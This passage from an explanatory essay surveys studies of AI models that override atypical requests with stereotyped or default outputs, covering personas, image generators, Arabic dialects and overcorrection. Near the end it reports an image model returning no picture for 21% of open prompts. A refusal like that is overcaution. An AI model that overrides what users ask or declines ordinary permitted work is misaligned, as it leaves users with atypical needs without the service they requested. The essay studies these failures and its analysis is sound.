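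A model's default did not predict these failures well. When the researchers gave the models the original survey questions, a model's preferred answer matched the stance it argued for more reliably only 51.5% of the time, barely more than chance. Similarly, in the clock tests, some models with a strong 10:10 default still drew the requested time.

All seven models are now old. The most capable, GPT-3.5, had almost no gap on race or gender, but on politics it fell from 100% to 83.5%. It also wrote the most uniform statements, so it gave nearly everyone with a particular stance the same reasons for it.

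*NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) tested more recent models on opinions about emigration from Nepal. The study defined six personas by four traits: position on migration, main reason for it, whether they put themselves, their family or their nation first, and emotional tone. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash each answered six questions as each persona, for 108 answers in total. Three native speakers labelled the answers without knowing which persona each prompt described.

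The answers matched the requested position on migration 59% of the time, the reason 75%, the priority 69% and the tone 77%, but only 33% of answers matched all four. Nyachhyon and colleagues conclude that models can adopt single traits but struggle to combine them. However, if the four traits had matched independently, about 24% of answers would have matched all four, so the result doesn't show that combining traits makes the task harder. Testing that would require prompts that specify only one trait. Some mismatches may also reflect ambiguity, because the same native speakers agreed only moderately about which persona real comments expressed.

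The researchers also compared individualist personas, which they considered close to Western defaults, with personas that put family or nation first. The requested priority appeared in 68.5% of answers for the individualist personas and 70.4% for the others. With 54 answers in each group, the study can rule out only differences of about 20 points or more, so it could not detect a gap as small as the average one Liu, Diab and Fried found. The two studies also compare different things, since a Nepali who puts family first is not atypical of Nepalis. The later result therefore doesn't show that newer models have overcome the earlier problem.

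Asking a model to speak for a whole group can also hide the group's atypical members. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models' survey answers with those of 60 US groups. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers closer to the group's, but only modestly. All the models poorly represented the opinions of some groups, including older, widowed and Mormon people. One OpenAI model's answers showed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, which leaves almost no room for disagreement within any group.

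Reward models, which developers use in post-training, may contribute to such differences. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured how well the preferences of seven reward models matched the opinions of different groups, and found that the order of the groups was similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.67). Adding a description of the target group to the prompt did not remove the bias. These reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, whereas Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The bias of a reward model may therefore differ from that of a finished assistant.

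### Black doctors and white children

Charity campaigns have long shown white helpers with suffering African children. Alenichev, Kingori and Grietens (2023), in *Reflections before the storm*, discuss how image generators reproduce such pictures. They tried to reverse the roles by asking Midjourney for scenes such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children".

*AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (Michigan Public, 2023) describes a team's attempts to get Midjourney to show Black African doctors treating white children. The children were Black in almost all of the more than 350 images, and the doctors were white in about 22. The team could not get Black doctors and white patients into one image, even with more specific prompts in which the doctors provided food, vaccines or medicine. Midjourney could draw Black African doctors or suffering white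 children when a prompt asked for only one of them, which suggests that the familiar scene crowded out the requested one.

The team also asked for traditional African healers helping white children. Of 152 images, 25 showed white men in beads and African-style prints. One showed a Black healer with a white child, whom Midjourney had dressed in a caricature of African clothing. In another set, 148 of 150 HIV patients were Black. The published example prompt, "HIV patient receiving care", doesn't mention race, so this result probably shows the model's default rather than a case of it overriding a request.

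Alenichev said that he had not designed a rigorous study, and the number of white doctors is his estimate. All the images came from one 2023 version of one generator, and the only retests have been informal. Axbom's *Generative AI can not generate its way out of prejudice* describes similarly poor results from the free web version of Stable Diffusion. *Artificial intelligence, real racism* (Sadki, 2026) reports a February 2026 talk in which Alenichev described getting the scene from Midjourney with a complex prompt. As he kept revising the picture, the doctor became white and the children became Black.

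Drift of this kind can happen even if each revision is fairly reliable. Suppose a model keeps an unusual feature in 80% of revisions and never restores it once lost. After five revisions, only 33% of pictures will still have it. A test that stops at the first successful picture would miss this loss.

Dai and colleagues found better evidence that stereotypes override explicit requests when they repeated their Qwen-Image test on Stable Diffusion 3. In scenes where the model had no stereotyped default, it followed requests for the stereotype and for its opposite equally often. Where the stereotyped default was strongest, requests for the stereotype succeeded 58.6 percentage points more often than requests for the opposite, and the stereotype appeared in 47.6% of images that were supposed to show the opposite.

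Other examples suggest that some associations are weaker in newer models but still present. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that three versions of Stable Diffusion all linked the word "African" with poverty. When the researchers prompted SDXL for men from particular African countries and added words to counter the stereotype, the results improved for some countries, but the Ethiopian men still looked poor. *Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum* (2024) recounts that models prompted for a "white terrorist" produced a bearded man who looked stereotypically Middle Eastern.

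Dai and colleagues found that a picture can't show whether a model followed a request about sexual orientation, disability, nationality or socioeconomic status. In these categories, the requests for the stereotype and for its opposite both succeeded in at most 12% of paired tests, often because the judge could see neither attribute. A low rate of visible stereotypes in these categories therefore doesn't show that a model serves those groups well.

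### Answers in the wrong language or dialect

When a language model answers in a language other than the one the user requested, or switches partway through, researchers call it language confusion. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) notes that this is more common for languages with little training data. One test, which *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses, covers 15 languages and includes English prompts that explicitly ask for an answer in another language. Its main measure is

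pass rate = responses with every line in the requested language / all responses

so a single line in English makes a response fail.

Dialects are harder to test because neighbouring ones share much of their vocabulary. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) asked models to continue conversations in either standard Arabic or the dialect of one of 13 countries. A language-identification program then checked whether each reply was in the requested variety. The table shows the results for five of the models.

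| Model | Match when asked for standard Arabic | Match when asked for a dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 45% |
| ALLaM-7B | 83% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 16% |
| Hala-9B | 87% | 2% |

The dialect scores are strict because a reply in a neighbouring country's dialect counts as a failure. The identification program may also make mistakes, since even the best models matched standard Arabic only about three quarters of the time.

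A separate translation test helps show what the models wrote instead. It scored dialectness on a scale where 0 is standard Arabic. Human translations into dialect averaged 0.61, as did GPT-5's, and Gemini's averaged 0.67. Hala-9B's averaged only 0.06, so it mostly overrode the requested dialect with standard Arabic. GPT-5 and Gemini did write dialect, so many of their failures in the conversation test were probably replies in another dialect or a more general colloquial Arabic. A speaker of a smaller dialect might then get a reply in a more widespread one.

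Lack of understanding doesn't explain GPT-5's results. It answered multiple-choice questions about local customs correctly 94.8% of the time in dialect and 94.3% in standard Arabic.

One possible explanation is that standard Arabic takes over inside the model while it processes a dialect. Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, tested this by examining how models represent the same sentences in standard Arabic and 25 dialects. For each token x from a dialect d and each competing variety c, they calculated

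Λ = p(d | x) / p(c | x)

A value below 1 means that the token's representation fits the competing variety better than its own. This happened in about 30% of comparisons, but these mismatches were not concentrated on any one variety. If none of the 26 varieties dominated, each would receive an average probability of about 1/26, or 0.038, from tokens of the others. The measured values were close to that.

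These results suggest that the dialects overlap but that standard Arabic does not dominate them inside the models. However, the models were older and fairly small, and the test examined how they processed sentences rather than how they generated them.

Sallouh and colleagues suggest several other causes, including the larger share of standard Arabic in the training data and its more uniform spelling. To see how spelling could matter, suppose a model gives a dialect word a total probability of 60%, divided equally among three spellings, and the standard word 40% under one spelling. A sampler that always picks the most likely option will choose the standard word, even though the dialect word is more likely overall, because each dialect spelling has only 20%.

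Ordinary measures of usefulness can miss a model's failure to use the right dialect. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025), native speakers rated the model AceGPT 90% for following the prompt but 29% for using the correct dialect. A model fine-tuned on Saudi dialect scored 92% and 69%. *AL-QASIDA* (2024) treats producing the correct variety as a prerequisite for judging the rest of the answer. Fine-tuning on many dialects at once seems harder. When Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on data from 13 countries, its dialect match rate rose only from 16.4% to 17.0%.

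There is less evidence about culturally specific objects. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) found that image models nearly always drew North American bacon and eggs for "standard breakfast". This is a default, because the prompt doesn't say whose breakfast it means. But people who eat something else have to add words that a North American user can leave out. Participants also said some pictures of their cultures looked wrong, but often could not explain why. Such errors are harder to check than the time on a clock, because a dish or ceremony may have many details that only a member of the culture would notice.

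### How averages hide the cost

Suppose that 95% of the requests a model receives are typical and succeed 98% of the time, while the other 5% are atypical and succeed 40% of the time. The overall success rate is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%

Now suppose that half of one user's requests are atypical. That user's success rate is

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 40% = 69%

A user's success rate generally falls by 5.8 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the share of their requests that are atypical. This has little effect on the overall success rate because few requests are atypical.

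The same arithmetic affects what developers choose to improve. Raising the success rate on typical requests from 98% to 99% adds 0.95 points to the overall rate. Developers would have to raise the success rate on atypical requests from 40% to 59% to gain as much. A team that tracks only the overall rate might therefore prefer the small improvement on typical requests, which helps most users, even though the user in the example would gain only half a point from it and 9.5 points from the improvement on atypical requests.

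Published results can hide similar differences. In the study by Liu, Diab and Fried, GPT-3.5 took the requested stance for 93.4% of the unexpected personas when averaged over politics, race and gender, but for only 83.5% of those in politics. Reporting results separately for typical and atypical requests would partly solve this, but measuring how much particular users lose would also require knowing what they ask for.

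### Whether this is unfair

The argument that these failures treat some users unfairly has five premises:

1. Some people contradict strong defaults more often than others do, in requests that are just as reasonable.
2. Models fail such requests more often than similar requests that agree with the default.
3. The failures cost these users time, money or a usable result.
4. The users are not responsible for this difference, and developers could reduce it at a reasonable cost.
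5. It is unfair to give people a worse service for reasons they aren't responsible for, if the provider could reduce the difference at a reasonable cost.

If all five are true, the failures are unfair to these users, even if developers intend no harm. The same argument applies to anyone who often makes atypical requests, whether or not they belong to a minority.

The tests with personas, images and dialects support the premise that models fail contrary requests more often, although many of the models tested are old. Some users plausibly make more of these requests, but none of these studies measured what different groups ask for. Fine-tuning produced a large gain for Saudi dialect and a very small one across 13 dialects, so developers may be able to fix some failures with much less effort than others.

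The bias may matter less because users can rephrase their requests. If every atypical request in the averaging example succeeded on a second attempt, the remaining burden would be small. Even if each new attempt had only the same 40% chance of success, users would need 2.5 attempts on average, compared with about one for typical requests.

Some requests need far more attempts, however. If Midjourney had drawn Black doctors with white patients 1% of the time, the chance of 350 failures in a row would have been about 3%. The true rate was probably lower, which means a user would have needed more than 100 attempts on average. Rewording also had only a limited effect in the tests of scenes that break natural laws. Even when rewording works, the people whose requests contradict the default have to do the extra work.

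The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for elegant older Africans on a fashion runway and got people who looked poor and wore tattered clothes. Rephrasing the request was not enough, and he succeeded only after supplying about 40 pictures, some of which he had edited himself. A user without those pictures, or the skill to prepare them, would have had to give up or accept the stereotype.

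Another objection is that defaults serve most people. This is a good reason to have defaults, since few users want to specify every detail of a picture, but it doesn't justify overriding the details they do specify. If one user asks for Black doctors and white patients and gets them, users who leave those details open can still get the usual picture. These users' interests conflict only when a prompt is ambiguous, as with "a full glass of wine", or when developers have to choose which kinds of request to work on first. The objection is stronger in the second case, because work on typical requests may help many more people.

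The bias can also harm people who never used the generator, such as those shown in a stereotyped picture that a charity publishes. Sadki describes aid organisations turning to a $50-a-month subscription because they can't afford a photographer who charges $2,000 a day. At the same event, Alenichev said that large organisations had "polluted the datasets" that smaller ones now have to use.

In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) doubt that better datasets would be a lasting solution. They argue that technical fixes can distract from the history behind the pictures, and want more investment in local photojournalism. More local photographs could also give future models better training data, so the two approaches are compatible.

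### When variety overrides the request

Developers can also overcorrect for this bias. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew Second World War German soldiers as Black and Asian people, and Google suspended the tool. Alenichev and two co-authors discuss this case and pictures of Black Vikings in *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (Africa Is a Country, 2024).

A prompt such as "a soldier" leaves ethnicity open, so it is reasonable for a system to vary it. A prompt for German soldiers in 1943 may not state an ethnicity either, but the army and the date imply one for nearly all of them. A system that varies every unstated attribute will therefore override requests that imply an attribute without stating it.

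A picture alone doesn't show whether forced variety caused the error. In the same article, 96 of 100 Midjourney images for "British slave trader" showed Black people, as did 81 of 100 for "British slave owner". Midjourney may have associated the word "slave" with Black people strongly enough to outweigh "British" and "trader". These pictures have the same kind of historical error as Gemini's, but removing a rule about variety would not correct an association learned from the training data.

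General instructions to be diverse can also replace one default with another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared ordinary prompts for people in various occupations with prompts designed to increase diversity. Given the diversity prompts, Grok-2 drew few or no white people in several occupations, and DALL-E 3 drew only women as chief executives and software engineers. The effects on race differed by model and occupation. DALL-E 3's chief executives, for example, became more evenly mixed by race.

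Corrections work better when they target a known stereotype. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts that left an attribute open, then scored Qwen-Image's pictures from 0 to 100. A picture earned points only if it still showed the requested scene, and less stereotyped pictures scored higher. The average was 27.4 for the original prompts and 26.6 when the rewriter received only a general instruction to reduce stereotypes. It rose to 36.0 when the instruction named the stereotype the prompt evoked. When a program had to find a relevant stereotype in a database, the average was 30.3, and it fell to 26.2 when the correct entry was removed.

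Some systems produce no image for certain prompts. In the same study, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21% of the open prompts, mostly in the race, religion and profession categories.
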